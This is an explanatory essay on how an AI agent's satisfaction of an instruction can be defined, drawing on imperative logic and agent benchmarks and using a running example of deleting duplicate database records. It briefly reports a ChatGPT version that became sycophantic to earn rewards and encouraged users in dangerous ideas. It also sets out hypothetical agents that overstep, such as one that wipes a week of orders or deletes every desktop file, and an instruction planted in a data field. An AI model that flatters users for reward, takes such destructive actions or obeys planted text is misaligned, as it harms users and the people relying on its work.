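# What it means for an AI agent to satisfy a user's instruction

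## What an instruction asks for, and six ways it can turn out

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs, editing files or using websites. A user tells it what to do, usually in ordinary language, and the agent satisfies the instruction if it carries it out, though it can be unclear what counts as carrying it out. Philosophers of language have argued for decades about when someone has fulfilled a command, and computer scientists have borrowed their theories to describe systems that act on other people's behalf. This work supports at least five different answers, which lead to different conclusions even in ordinary cases.

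### Agents and the instructions people give them

Unlike a chatbot that only answers, an AI agent also takes actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt as it works through several steps with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. Developers make this possible by connecting a language model to tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among these tools.

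A user gives an agent a task and leaves it to work out the steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes how the language model chooses which actions to take, how many, and in what order as it works. An agent doing a financial analyst's job might query a database, fetch market data, run a calculation and email the result, though nobody specified that sequence beforehand. The same instruction can therefore lead to many different sequences of actions, including some the user would never have chosen.

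An instruction is any request, order or direction that a user gives an agent. The definition has to cover every grammatical form because people often don't use imperatives. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) classified 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Among the prompts that asked for something, 34.1% were imperatives in 2023 and 28.0% in 2025. The rest included questions ("Can you translate this song?"), statements ("I need this song translated"), fragments, and pasted text with no stated request.

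Users also became less likely to name the action they wanted, with the share of task-setting prompts that did so falling from 62.9% in 2023 to 48.0% in 2025. Part of that drop comes from mid-conversation replies such as "Try again", which depend on earlier messages, but the share also fell in opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%. These are chats that people chose to share, so they are only indirect evidence of how users address agents. If the habit carries over, an agent will often have to infer from context what the user wants done.

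### Satisfaction in place of truth

Suppose instead that the user names the action. A shop owner gives an agent access to the customer database and writes, "Delete the duplicate customer records."

If the owner had written "The database contains duplicate customer records", somebody could have checked and answered "That's not true", but that answer makes no sense as a reply to the instruction. Linguists use this reply as a test, and Kaufmann (2019), in *Imperatives*, shows that it fails on "Close the window!" She also quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that an imperative sentence has a sense, but one for which the question of truth cannot arise.

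A few theorists disagree. Charlow surveys them in *The Meaning of Imperatives*, beginning with the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed that "Eat your vegetables" means the same as "I command that you eat your vegetables", a sentence that can be true. Others equate the imperative with "You must eat your vegetables". Charlow finds Lewis's proposal very implausible, since people use imperatives for much besides commanding, and has milder doubts about the second. The dispute matters less here, because truth in Lewis's sense does not show whether anyone has carried out the instruction. On Lewis's account, the shop owner's sentence became true as soon as the owner issued the command, and it would stay true if every duplicate were still in the database.

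Philosophers describe instructions as satisfied or violated. In *Imperatives, Logic of*, Vranas (2010) defines "Go" as satisfied exactly if you go and violated exactly if you don't. The encyclopedia entry *Speech Acts* treats truth as one kind of satisfaction, so an assertion is satisfied when it captures how things are, and an imperative when the world comes to conform to it.

The two cases differ in what has to change when words and world don't match. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle explains this with a story from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife: beans, butter, bacon and bread. A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the door the two lists are identical, but the man was supposed to make his purchases fit his list, while the detective was supposed to make his list fit the purchases.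 Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit. If the man in fact bought pork chops, the detective can correct his list by changing "bacon" to "pork chops", but the shopper can't fix his mistake by editing his own list.

An agent deals with both reports and instructions. If it tells the shop owner that it removed forty duplicates when it removed only thirty-nine, it can correct the report by changing the number, but it still has to delete the fortieth duplicate to satisfy the instruction.

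### Content and force

The same analysis separates an instruction's content from its force. Its content is what would count as carrying it out. Its force is what the speaker is doing in uttering it, such as ordering, requesting or advising. *Speech Acts* illustrates the split with "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut". All three concern the door's being shut, but a speaker uses the first to ask whether it is, the second to command that it be shut and the third to assert that it is.

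The same content can be expressed with different force. Searle observes that when a general asks a private to clean up the room, it is probably an order, but when the private says the same words to the general, it is a suggestion or a request. Charlow gives other examples. "Have a piece of fruit" is an invitation, and "To get to Union Square, take Broadway" is guidance. A visitor who takes Broadway does what the words describe but had no obligation to do so.

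Vranas calls an imperative binding when there is an undefeated reason to do what it prescribes, meaning one that nothing else outweighs or cancels. An instruction can therefore be binding even if nobody satisfies it, and people sometimes carry out instructions that aren't binding.

For AI systems, written policies now set out which instructions are binding. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. Root rules fixed by OpenAI come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers who build on the models, instructions from users, and default guidelines that context can override. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority of their own. Suppose a prankster types "delete every record in this table" into the notes field of an order. The instruction is clear, but under OpenAI's ranking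 an agent that reads it should not act on it unless someone with authority has told the agent to follow what it finds there. Authority in this sense is narrower than force as philosophers use the word, but the two are related, since Searle counts the relative status of speaker and hearer among the things that determine force.

### Pleasing the user and doing the right thing

Satisfying an instruction is different from pleasing the person who gave it. An agent that deletes nothing and reports success may delight the shop owner until the next mailing goes out. Another may delete exactly the right records and annoy an owner who was used to the old list. An agent can also learn to please users when there is no task to complete. *How to Count AIs* (2026) recounts how one version of ChatGPT learned that positive responses to users earned it rewards, became radically sycophantic, and encouraged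 some users in dangerous ideas. OpenAI now describes avoiding sycophancy as a default behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

Satisfying an instruction is also different from doing what ought to be done. If a user asks for help making a bomb, OpenAI wants its models to put safety boundaries ahead of the request. Helping would satisfy the instruction, but refusing is the right thing to do, so "satisfied" should not be read as a word of praise. The philosopher Iason Gabriel lists following instructions as only one of several things an AI could be aligned with.

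Hard cases remain even if we set these two questions aside. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It classes this as a risk of pursuing the wrong objective, one cause of which is misunderstanding the task, and distinguishes it from harmful instructions and execution errors. But an empty desktop is, in one sense, clean, so explaining where the assistant went wrong requires an account of the instruction's content.

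### Five views of satisfaction

The same words can express more than one instruction. Vranas imagines someone who leaves a room because they want to, without having heard the order "Get out". He says the sentence can express either of two prescriptions, which is his word for what an imperative expresses, as a statement expresses a proposition. One is that you get out, for whatever reason, and the other is that you get out because of the order. The person in his example satisfies only the first. Vranas uses this distinction to answer the suggestion that the order was satisfied but not obeyed.

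The five views differ on what it takes to satisfy an instruction. On the state view, an instruction is satisfied when the world ends up in a state that the instruction describes, which the philosopher Charles Hamblin called extensional satisfaction. On the act view, it is satisfied when the agent performs an action of the kind requested. Fine (2018), in *Compliance and Command I*, builds this idea into the meaning of imperatives by defining that meaning through the actions that comply with them or contravene them. On the obedience view, it is satisfied only when the agent does the thing because the user told it to. Hamblin's wholehearted satisfaction is a related, demanding condition, which requires the agent to hold a plan for fulfilling the command and act on it throughout. Reed and Norman (2007) express this condition in formal logic in *A formal characterisation of Hamblin's action-state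 semantics*. On the intent view, an instruction is satisfied when the user gets what they meant or were aiming at. On the delegation view, it is satisfied when the agent does what it could reasonably take the user to have entrusted to it. Norman and Reed take a similar approach in *A Logic of Delegation*, which studies how an agent acquires, transfers and discharges responsibility.

### Six versions of one instruction

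The shop owner's instruction can turn out in at least six ways. In each, the database holds pairs of records under the same name, and the owner believes they are duplicates and tells the agent, "Delete the duplicate customer records." In the first five, the owner is right, and both records in each pair belong to one customer.

- Version 1: The agent removes one record of each pair, as asked. Nothing else changes.
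- Version 2: A colleague of the owner has written a script, a short program, for the same job. It removes the duplicates before the agent acts.
- Version 3: The agent restores last week's backup of the database, which has no duplicates in it. The shop loses a week of orders.
- Version 4: The agent deletes one record of each pair, and in every case it deletes the newer one. The newer records held the customers' current addresses.
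- Version 5: The agent never processes the owner's message. It was already running a routine clean-up of the database, however, and the clean-up makes the same deletions as in version 1.
- Version 6: The agent looks into the pairs and finds that the records belong to different people who happen to share a name. It deletes nothing and tells the owner so.

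## The view that the resulting state of the world decides

On the state view, the shop owner's agent has carried out "Delete the duplicate customer records" if the database ends up with no duplicates. It makes no difference who removed them, how, or why. Logicians arrived at this view by applying the tools they already used for statements to commands. Engineers rely on it, usually without the theory, whenever they test an agent by checking the files or database it leaves behind.

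### From worlds to changes

A possible world is a complete way things could go. Many philosophers identify the content of a statement with the set of worlds in which it is true, so the content of "The door is shut" is the set of worlds where the door is shut. On the state view, "Shut the door!" has the same content, and the command is satisfied if the actual world is in that set.

The logician Brian Chellas worked this idea out in the late 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* credits him with the first clearly semantic account in its field. He modelled commands on obligations. Orders rule out some possible worlds, and a commander has ordered whatever holds in all the worlds that remain. Each new instruction shrinks the set of remaining worlds, and the agent's job is to end up in one of them.

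The philosopher Colin McGinn offered a simpler variant, which Mastop (2005) rejects in *What Can You Do?*. McGinn reads "Go home" as "Make it the case that you go home", which the hearer fulfils if and only if "You go home" is true. Mastop objects that going home differs from making it the case that one goes home. He adds that a person can make it the case that James has a cat, although no imperative commands that state directly. This second objection is about the grammar of imperatives and matters less for AI agents, whose users often just describe the state they want. The first is more serious because it suggests that a command is about doing something, which a set of worlds may leave out.

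Looking only at the end state also ignores the starting state. If a user writes "Raise the price by ten per cent", a final price of 110 is right only if the price was 100 before. Krister Segerberg's account of commands can handle this because it draws on dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning about programs. Dynamic logic treats an action as a relation that pairs each starting state with the states in which the action may end. A command then specifies which later states are permitted from the present one. The shop owner's instruction permits a move from state *s* to state *s′* if *s′* has exactly one record for each customer in *s*. A stricter version adds that everything else in *s′* must match *s*, which matters a great deal when an agent does more than the owner wanted.

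Hamblin's worlds are richer still because they include what people do and what merely happens at each moment, as well as the state of things. They can therefore cover an instruction such as "Whistle", which leaves nothing behind to inspect. An instruction is extensionally satisfied if the actual world is one in which the thing commanded comes about. The person in Vranas's example who never heard "Get out" satisfies the order in this sense.

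### Seeing to it

An obvious weakness of the simple state view is that it can count an instruction as satisfied when the agent has done nothing. For example, the power might fail just after a user tells an agent to turn off the light, leaving the room dark before the agent acts.

Vranas distinguishes impersonal from personal instructions. "Let there be no light in the room" is impersonal, so a power failure satisfies it. "Someone turn off the light" is personal, because somebody has to act. "Max, turn off the light" is narrower still, because Max has to be the one who acts. Nuel Belnap, the logician who did most to develop this line of thought, held that the content of every imperative involves an agent, whatever its force. Žarnić (2011), in *Dynamic Models in Imperative Logic*, defends a similar reading by comparing two paraphrases of "Shut the door!" He finds "Let it be the case that the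 door is shut" closer to a wish, whereas "See to it that the door is shut" makes clear that the hearer must act.

Belnap and his colleague Michael Perloff built a logic around the phrase "sees to it that", which they shortened to "stit". Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, sets out their theory and compares it with his own earlier one. It pictures time as a tree with a single past and many possible futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. When an agent chooses, it selects a group of the histories still open to it, and chance and other agents settle which history in that group becomes actual. Agent *a* sees to it that *A* at time *t* in history *h* if there is an earlier time *t′* such that:

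1. *A* is true at *t* in every history that belongs to the same choice by *a* at *t′* as *h* does.
2. *A* is false at *t* in at least one history that was still open at *t′*.

Condition 1 means that the agent's choice guaranteed the result, and condition 2 means that the result was not settled anyway. Chellas's earlier account had only a counterpart of condition 1, requiring the result to hold in every history under the agent's control or responsive to its actions. He points out that, on this account, every agent sees to whatever had to happen, including the truths of logic. He came to find this hard to believe, as Belnap and Perloff did.

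Condition 2 rules out the power failure case. If the light was going to be out at *t* whatever the agent chose, the agent did not see to it that the light was out. Condition 1 rules out a different kind of luck. Suppose an agent sends a deletion request over a connection that sometimes drops, and this time the request gets through. The agent's choice did not guarantee the deletion, so strictly speaking the agent did not see to it. This is too strict for everyday use because almost nothing an agent does over a network is certain to work, so anyone applying the logic has to ignore remote chances of failure.

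However, a lucky guess still meets both conditions. If the owner asks the agent to remove the older of two records, and the agent picks one without checking the dates and happens to be right, its choice guaranteed that the older record would be removed, and it could have chosen otherwise. The conditions concern what the agent's choice made certain, not what the agent knew.

The logic also gives clear, though sometimes surprising, answers about other people's work. If a colleague has already removed all forty duplicates, the agent cannot see to their removal. If the colleague removed only thirty-nine and nobody else was going to finish, an agent that deletes the last one sees to it that there are no duplicates, even though it did a fortieth of the work. This is because its choice guarantees a result that was not already settled.

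Delegation is harder to account for. Chellas shows that Belnap and Perloff's logic agrees with the old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. If one agent sees to it that another sees to something, the first agent sees to it too. But Belnap and Perloff also assume that any combination of choices by different agents at the same moment is possible. No agent can then see to it that a different agent sees to something, because the other could always choose differently. Chellas finds this bizarre and suggests dropping the assumption. If the assumption stays, an AI agent that divides a job among other agents never sees to it that they do their parts, however closely it directs them.

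### Two checks on the end state

Both the plain view and the refined one need a description of the state the user wants. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, shows how a robot planner can produce one. If the instruction is "move all the dishes from the table to the sink" and there are two dishes on the table, a language model might well propose a plan that moves only one. That plan could look sensible and be likely to work, but it wouldn't satisfy the instruction.

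Agia's planner, Text2Motion, therefore begins by turning the instruction into a goal condition. It gives a language model the instruction, a list of the objects in the scene and a small set of relations that the robot can test, such as one object being on or under another. The model outputs one or more goals, each a set of relations between particular objects. For the dishes, the goal would be that both are in the sink. If the instruction leaves a choice, the model lists alternatives. For example, if the instruction is to push two boxes under a rack, the model can list the yellow and blue boxes as one goal and the yellow and red as another.

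The planner then defines a function *F* that takes a state *s* and returns 1 if any of the goals holds in *s* and 0 otherwise. A sequence of *H* robot skills, such as picking and placing, satisfies the instruction if and only if *F*(*s*) = 1 for at least one of the states *s*₂ to *s*ₕ₊₁ that the planner predicts will follow. When the planner finds such a state, it ends the plan there and returns the plan for execution. This is the possible-worlds account on a small scale, since the list of alternative goals describes a set of acceptable states.

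The condition's accuracy depends on how well the model translates the instruction, and the condition is tested on predicted states. Agia therefore gives each test task a separate, true goal and records an execution failure when a plan meets the predicted condition but the robot doesn't achieve the true goal.

A test can instead check the actual state after the job is finished. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents this way. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent talks to it, follows the company's written policy and uses software tools to look up or change records. The benchmark has 165 tasks across the two businesses (*When Interfaces Speak*, 2026). When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with a reference copy showing how it should look after correct service. The agent must also have told the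 customer any facts the task calls for. The score doesn't depend on the steps the agent took, so it may look up records in any sequence and any number of times.

In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or only the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. Yao and colleagues wrote each task to allow only one correct outcome because the grading program has a single reference state. If the customer had been happy with either, an agent could have done its job properly and still failed by choosing the one that didn't match the reference state.

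Yao and colleagues also concede that passing doesn't prove the agent served the customer well. The policy may require the agent to get the customer's explicit agreement before it changes an order, but an agent that skips this step can still leave the database in exactly the right state.

### The case for the view

The main attraction of this view is that success is easy to check. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, says of the successor it released in 2025 that every completed task leaves a measurable change in the simulated system, so nobody has to rely on subjective grading or another language model's opinion. *When Interfaces Speak* used an exact match on the final database to grade a new set of tasks as recently as October 2026.

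Designers can also build tasks in which the order of steps affects the final state. In banking tasks that Sierra added in 2026, an agent may have to handle a disputed transaction and a request for a higher credit limit under policies that interact. If it skips a step or takes them in the wrong order, the database ends up wrong. The state view can therefore take account of process whenever process affects the final state. τ-bench can't detect that a customer's agreement is missing because the database doesn't record agreement.

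The view also leaves the agent free to choose its method, as ordinary instructions seem to do. Fox (2014), in *The Semantics of Imperatives*, notes that "Eat an apple" leaves the hearer to choose the apple, and that an instruction seems to permit whatever is needed to satisfy it, unless something overrides that permission. A user who wants a file renamed rarely minds whether the agent uses a menu or types a command. Because the same test applies to every method, it allows a fair comparison between a person, a simple script and an AI agent.

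Checks on the end state often go wrong because they define the acceptable states badly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 57 runs marked as failures by OSWorld, a benchmark that inspects the final state of a virtual computer. In eight of the runs (14.0%), the agent had found a valid solution that the checker rejected. The same audit found no wrong verdicts in 24 failed runs on another benchmark, WorkArena, so the problem is avoidable, but it is common. The Princeton page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Sierra included fixes from outside users in its 2026 release. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) found office tasks where the instruction said "more than" but the answer key sometimes used "less than", so agents that followed the instruction lost marks.

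These faults weaken the claim that the state view makes checking easy, because someone first has to work out every end state that would satisfy the instruction, and the user's sentence rarely lists them. The faults don't count against the view itself, since an auditor can call the OSWorld verdicts mistaken only by judging that the instruction allowed the agent's end state.

### Post the letter or burn it

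The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross raised the best-known objection in 1941. It starts from a natural idea about how one command can follow from another. A statement follows from others if it must be true whenever they are all true. In the same way, on this idea, one command follows from another if it must be satisfied whenever the other is.

Every world in which a letter is posted is also one in which it is posted or burned. So on this view, the command "Post the letter or burn it" follows from "Post the letter". Yet nobody who asks for a letter to be posted has asked for it to be posted or burned, and a person who was told to post it or burn it could comply by burning it.

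Adding "sees to it that" doesn't remove the difficulty. If an agent sees to it that the letter is posted, its choice also guarantees that the letter is posted or burned. As long as the agent could have left the letter on the table, that wider result wasn't settled beforehand. Both of Belnap and Perloff's conditions then hold, so the agent has seen to it that the letter is posted or burned.

*Logic and Semantics for Imperatives* (Charlow 2013) gives a related case that is closer to the work of an AI agent. A film director says, "Put the stunt double in a protective suit and light him on fire!" Anyone who does both has lit the stunt double on fire, so "Light the stunt double on fire!" seems to follow. AI agents routinely split an instruction into smaller ones. If a user writes "Back up the database and delete the old copy", an agent that passes only "Delete the old copy" to a helper makes the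 same mistake as someone who treats the second half of the director's instruction as an instruction on its own.

### Kenny's reversal

In the 1960s, the philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed a different standard, that reasoning about what to do should preserve satisfactoriness. It should never lead from a plan that would satisfy a person's wishes to one that would not. According to *A logic and semantics for imperatives*, Kenny starts from the idea that every imperative refers to a set of wishes held by the person who issues it.

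This standard reverses the direction of inference. An agent may move from "Post the letter" to another plan only if carrying out that plan guarantees that the letter gets posted. "Post the letter or burn it" fails because it can be carried out by burning the letter. Kenny's rule also fits how people and machines plan, since they look for something that would be enough to reach the goal. Text2Motion similarly accepts a plan when the plan's predicted effects include a goal state.

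But the rule also permits any extra action, however destructive, as long as the agent does what it was told. A plan to delete both the duplicates and the order history is sure to satisfy the wish behind "Delete the duplicate customer records", because anyone who carries it out has deleted the duplicates. The rule therefore lets an agent move from the owner's instruction to that plan.

Kenny answered that a plan is satisfactory only relative to a particular set of wishes. The shop owner also wants to keep the order history, and once that wish is included, the combined plan is no longer satisfactory. Every conclusion is therefore provisional, since one more wish can overturn it. Kenny's answer also depends on the agent knowing what the owner wants beyond the instruction, which brings the account close to the intent view.

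### What defenders of the state view can reply

Defenders can answer Ross by denying that satisfaction and commanding follow the same rules. Fox suggests that some of these puzzles come from confusing what someone has actually commanded with what would satisfy the command. Posting the letter would satisfy "Post the letter or burn it", but nobody gave that instruction. Burning it does not satisfy "Post the letter". On this reply, the state view gives the correct result for the original instruction in both cases, and Ross's argument counts only against using satisfaction to infer what else has been ordered.

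The rule that generates Ross's paradox, that one instruction implies another exactly when satisfying the first guarantees satisfying the second, also gives wrong results in other cases. Vranas considers an instruction that an admissions website might give, "If your GRE score is at least 600, apply". It implies "If your score is at least 700, apply", but the rule rejects this inference, because an applicant with 650 who applies satisfies the first instruction and neither satisfies nor violates the second, whose condition is not met. The rule also accepts a bad inference, from the instruction for 600 to the same one for 500, because anyone who has at least 600 and applies also has at least 500 and applies.

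Charlow adds that "ought" raises the same puzzles. From "You ought to post the letter" it seems to follow that you ought to post it or burn it, yet no one concludes that a semantic account of "ought" is hopeless. Fine goes further and blocks Ross's inference by defining a command's meaning by the actions that comply with it.

With Fox's distinction, the state view works as a test of whether an agent carried out an instruction. An agent that has to break an instruction into parts still needs another principle for doing so, one that keeps the protective suit and the fire together.

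The state view can handle unrequested extras by using the strict version of the relation between present and later states, on which nothing else may change. Test designers already do something similar. *When Interfaces Speak* describes AppWorld, a benchmark of 750 tasks in which agents write programs to operate everyday apps. According to the paper, AppWorld tests the final state for both task completion and unintended changes. Deciding which changes to allow is difficult. Deleting a record may also update a log and alter the total number of customers, and no sensible owner would object. Someone has to list the tolerable changes for each task, because the instruction seldom specifies them.

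### Verdicts on the six versions

On the plain state view, the agent's instruction is satisfied in all six versions of the shop owner's story, provided the state it describes is a database without duplicate records. Version 1 is uncontroversial. Versions 2 and 5 count because only the resulting state matters, even though a colleague's script produced it in version 2, and a routine clean-up produced it in version 5 while the owner's message went unprocessed. The restored backup in version 3 has no duplicates. In version 4 each customer has one record left, although it is the one with the old address. Version 6 is the oddest case because the records belonged to different people, so there were never any duplicates and the instruction was satisfied before the owner wrote it.

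Requiring the agent to see to the result changes two of these verdicts. In version 2 the duplicates were gone before the agent made any choice, and in version 6 there was nothing to bring about, so the agent did not see to the result in either case. Version 5 still passes if the agent itself chose to start the clean-up and that choice guaranteed the deletions. Belnap and Perloff's conditions require the choice to come before the result, but it can also come before the instruction.

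The strict relation, under which nothing else may change, rules out version 3 because a week of orders disappeared. It doesn't help with version 4, where the agent deleted one record from each pair and touched nothing else, and the owner never said which record to keep.

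## The view that the agent's action must match the request

On the act view, the shop owner's agent has carried out "Delete the duplicate customer records" if it has deleted the duplicate customer records. Success depends on what the agent did, rather than on the state of the database afterward. Kit Fine gives the most precise version of the view in *Compliance and Command I*. For Fine, the meaning of an imperative consists of two sets of actions, those that comply with it and those that contravene it.

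### The robot and the vase

Fine argues for starting from actions by imagining a robot. Someone who wants a vase on a table can tell the robot to put it there, or can tell it only to make it the case that the vase is on the table. With the second wording, the robot has to work out how, and we can't be sure what else it will do. It might push everything else onto the floor to make room, since the vase would still end up on the table. When an instruction names an action, the user knows roughly what the robot will do.

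How much of the action a request specifies depends on its verb. "Put" leaves the robot to choose its grip and route, and it could still knock over a lamp on the way. "Delete" names a fairly definite operation in database software, but "sort out" specifies almost nothing about what to do. Many users, like many of those in Šekrst and Karlić's sample, name no action at all. If the shop owner had written "The duplicates need to go", the agent could delete them, merge them into the remaining records or move them to an archive. On the act view, we can't judge what the agent did until we decide which verb the owner's sentence stands for, which usually means asking what the owner had in mind.

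### Actions with parts

Compliance in Fine's sense is exact, so the whole of a complying action must be relevant to the instruction. In *Compliance and Conjunction*, Elgin gives the example "Shut the door". If someone shuts the door and opens the window, the combined action does not comply exactly, but shutting the door does.

This makes sense only if actions have parts, much as objects do. Fine also assumes that any actions have a fusion, which is the smallest action that contains them all. If *d* is deleting a duplicate record and *e* is sending an email, then *d* + *e* is the action of doing both and nothing more.

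Each simple instruction comes with its complying and contravening actions, and rules for "and", "or" and "not" settle the rest:

- **And:** An action complies with "A and B" if it is the fusion of an action that complies with A and an action that complies with B. It contravenes "A and B" if it contravenes either one.
- **Or:** An action complies with "A or B" if it complies with either one. It contravenes "A or B" if it is the fusion of an action that contravenes A and an action that contravenes B.
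- **Not:** An action complies with "Don't do A" if it contravenes A, and contravenes "Don't do A" if it complies with A.

Suppose the database holds a single duplicate, and the agent can either delete it (*d*) or keep it (*k*). The owner also wants a customer list by email. The agent can put the list in the message itself (*e*₁), attach it as a file (*e*₂) or send nothing (*n*). The rules then give these results:

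| Instruction | Actions that comply | Actions that contravene |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the duplicate | *d* | *k* |
| Email me the list | *e*₁, *e*₂ | *n* |
| Delete the duplicate and email me the list | *d* + *e*₁, *d* + *e*₂ | *k*, *n* |
| Delete the duplicate or email me the list | *d*, *e*₁, *e*₂ | *k* + *n* |
| Don't email me the list | *n* | *e*₁, *e*₂ |

The last row depends on treating an omission as an action, because the agent complies by not doing something. Elgin notes that "Do not bring dessert" relies on the same assumption.

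A fusion of actions has no order. An agent told to back up the database and delete the old copy might delete the old copy first, and lose everything if the backup then fails. If the backup works, the fusion of the two actions is the same in either order, so the rule for "and" does not distinguish this agent from one that backs up first. *A Mimamsa Inspired Framework For Instruction Sequencing In AI Agents* (2025) has separate rules for instructions to be followed in sequence, in parallel or by choosing among them. The name refers to the Mimamsa school of Indian philosophy, which studied how to interpret ritual commands. The framework represents each instruction as an action paired with no object, one object or several, so the shop owner's instruction would pair *delete* with the duplicate records. The account is mixed, though, because whether an instruction counts as satisfied also depends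 on the state of the system and the agent's goals.

### One arm or both

Exactness lets Fine distinguish instructions that the state view has to treat as the same. Someone raises an arm if and only if they raise one or both arms, so "Raise an arm" and "Raise one or both arms" are satisfied in the same possible worlds. But if *l* is raising the left arm and *r* is raising the right, *l* and *r* each comply exactly with both instructions, while *l* + *r* complies exactly only with "Raise one or both arms".

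The difference matters when a user asks an assistant to reserve a meeting room and it reserves two. On the state view, the instruction is satisfied because the user has a room. On Fine's account, each reservation complies with the instruction, but the two together do not.

This result depends on the rules the theorist chooses. Champollion (2024), in *Truthmaker Semantics and Natural Language Semantics*, reviews theories that, like Fine's, explain meaning through truthmakers, the states or events that make a sentence true. In some of these theories, "A or B" also covers doing both. If "Raise an arm" means the same as "Raise your left arm or raise your right arm", then in those theories raising both arms complies with it, and the contrast with "Raise one or both arms" disappears.

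Champollion describes a similar problem with a rule that some theories add to make their logic tidier. Under this rule, if a small state and a larger one that contains it both make a sentence true, so does any state in between. Take "One or all of the children ate the cookie", said of three children. The sentence is true if one child ate it or if all three ate it together, but the rule also makes it true if two did. With the same rule for commands, an agent told to consult one or all of three reviewers could comply by consulting two. A theorist who wants instructions to mean what users take them to mean has to accept a less tidy logic.

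### Why "open the window" does not lead to arson

Ross's paradox was that "Post the letter" seemed to imply "Post the letter or burn it". Fine avoids it by requiring more of entailment, the relation in which one instruction follows from another. Instruction A entails instruction B if and only if:

1. Every action that complies with A contains an action that complies with B.
2. Every action that complies with B is part of an action that complies with A.

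An action counts as part of itself here. In Elgin's example, John hears "Open the window" and infers "Open the window or burn down the building". Let *w* be opening the window and *b* burning down the building, and suppose for simplicity that there is one way of doing each. Only *w* complies with "Open the window". By the rule for "or", both *w* and *b* comply with the instruction John infers.

Condition 1 holds, because *w* contains itself and *w* complies with the longer instruction. Condition 2 requires *b* to be part of an action that complies with "Open the window". The only such action is *w*, opening the window, and *b*, burning down the building, is not part of it. Condition 2 therefore fails, so "Open the window" does not entail "Open the window or burn down the building".

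Good inferences are still valid on this view. In Champollion's example, "Stamp this letter and post it!" entails "Post this letter!" Both conditions hold because stamping and posting the letter contains posting it, and posting it is part of stamping and posting it.

Condition 1 also fixes the problem with Kenny's rule, which let an agent move from "Delete the duplicate customer records" to a plan for deleting the duplicates and the order history. If *h* is deleting the order history, the plan calls for *d* + *h*. Deleting the duplicates does not contain *d* + *h*, so the instruction does not entail the plan. An agent that reasons by Fine's definition therefore can't infer extra work from an instruction, just as it can't infer extra options.

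The film director's instruction, "Put the stunt double in a protective suit and light him on fire!", entails "Light him on fire!" by the same two steps as in the letter example. Fine's account explains why a helper who only lights the fire has not done what the director asked, since that is just part of a complying action. But the inference that led the helper to do this is valid on Fine's account. An AI agent that splits up its instructions would still need some way to recognise that it should not light the fire without the suit.

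### Who has to do it

The rules for "and", "or" and "not" don't specify who performs the action. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, makes the performer central by treating the content of an imperative as a property that the addressee is to have. The content of "Move!" is then roughly the property of moving.

Roberts reasons that people who accept an instruction form an intention, and that people can intend only what they themselves will do. I can believe that the door is shut, but I can only intend to shut it or to make sure that someone does. A speaker who gives an instruction proposes that the hearer adopt an intention, so the instruction's content should be the kind of thing a person can intend.

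The full definition limits the property to doing the thing in good time in every applicable circumstance. A future circumstance is applicable if doing the thing is feasible and fits the addressee's goals at that point better than not doing it. This allows for unstated conditions. For example, a teacher who tells a pupil to finish some homework doesn't expect the pupil to come to harm over it.

Roberts holds that speakers use imperatives to propose actions, and explicitly declines to treat imperatives as standing for actions. In practice, this account differs from Fine's because it requires the right agent to do what was asked but does not require it to do nothing else. An agent that deletes both the duplicates and the order history still has the property of deleting the duplicates, even though nobody wanted the order history deleted. Roberts acknowledges that the account leaves Ross's paradox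 open.

Instructions to groups complicate the requirement. Roberts observes that if a diner spills soup and calls out "Somebody clean up this mess!", the head waiter's job is less to clean it up than to make sure someone does. If twenty people accept the instruction "Four of you lift this piano!" and one of the four lifters drops out, another of the twenty should step in. When a user addresses a whole group, an AI agent coordinating several helpers is in much the same position as the head waiter.

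The case is harder when the user addresses a single agent and that agent passes the job on. Much seems to depend on the verb again. We say that someone built a house even if they hired builders, but not that they read a contract if only their assistant read it. Similarly, an agent that has a helper delete the duplicates could fairly claim to have deleted them. If a lawyer tells it to read every clause and it forwards the file to a cheaper model, its claim to have read them is much weaker.

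### Two beakers and a button

Elgin raises the most serious difficulty for exact compliance. Jack is in a room with two empty beakers, and Jill tells him, "Fill one beaker with Red and fill one beaker with Blue". Red and Blue are liquids. Jack has a jug of Blue but no jug of Red. He can also press a button that fills one beaker with Red and half-fills the other with Blue, and does nothing else. Jack presses it, then tops up the half-full beaker from the jug.

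Jack seems to have done exactly as he was told. As Elgin remarks, it would be odd for Jill to watch all this and then ask Jack when he was going to comply. He must have complied by pressing the button and topping up the beaker, because he did nothing else that could count as complying. Someone who knew only that Jack had done those two things would know that he had carried out the instruction.

Fine's rule for "and" gives the opposite answer, that Jack has not complied. It requires his whole action to be the fusion of one action that complies exactly with "Fill one beaker with Red" and another that complies exactly with "Fill one beaker with Blue". Pressing the button does too much for the Red instruction, since it also puts Blue in a beaker, and too little for the Blue instruction. Pouring from the jug adds no Red and only finishes filling the beaker with Blue. The whole action doesn't comply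 exactly with either instruction, since it also fills the other beaker. So there are no two actions of the required kind.

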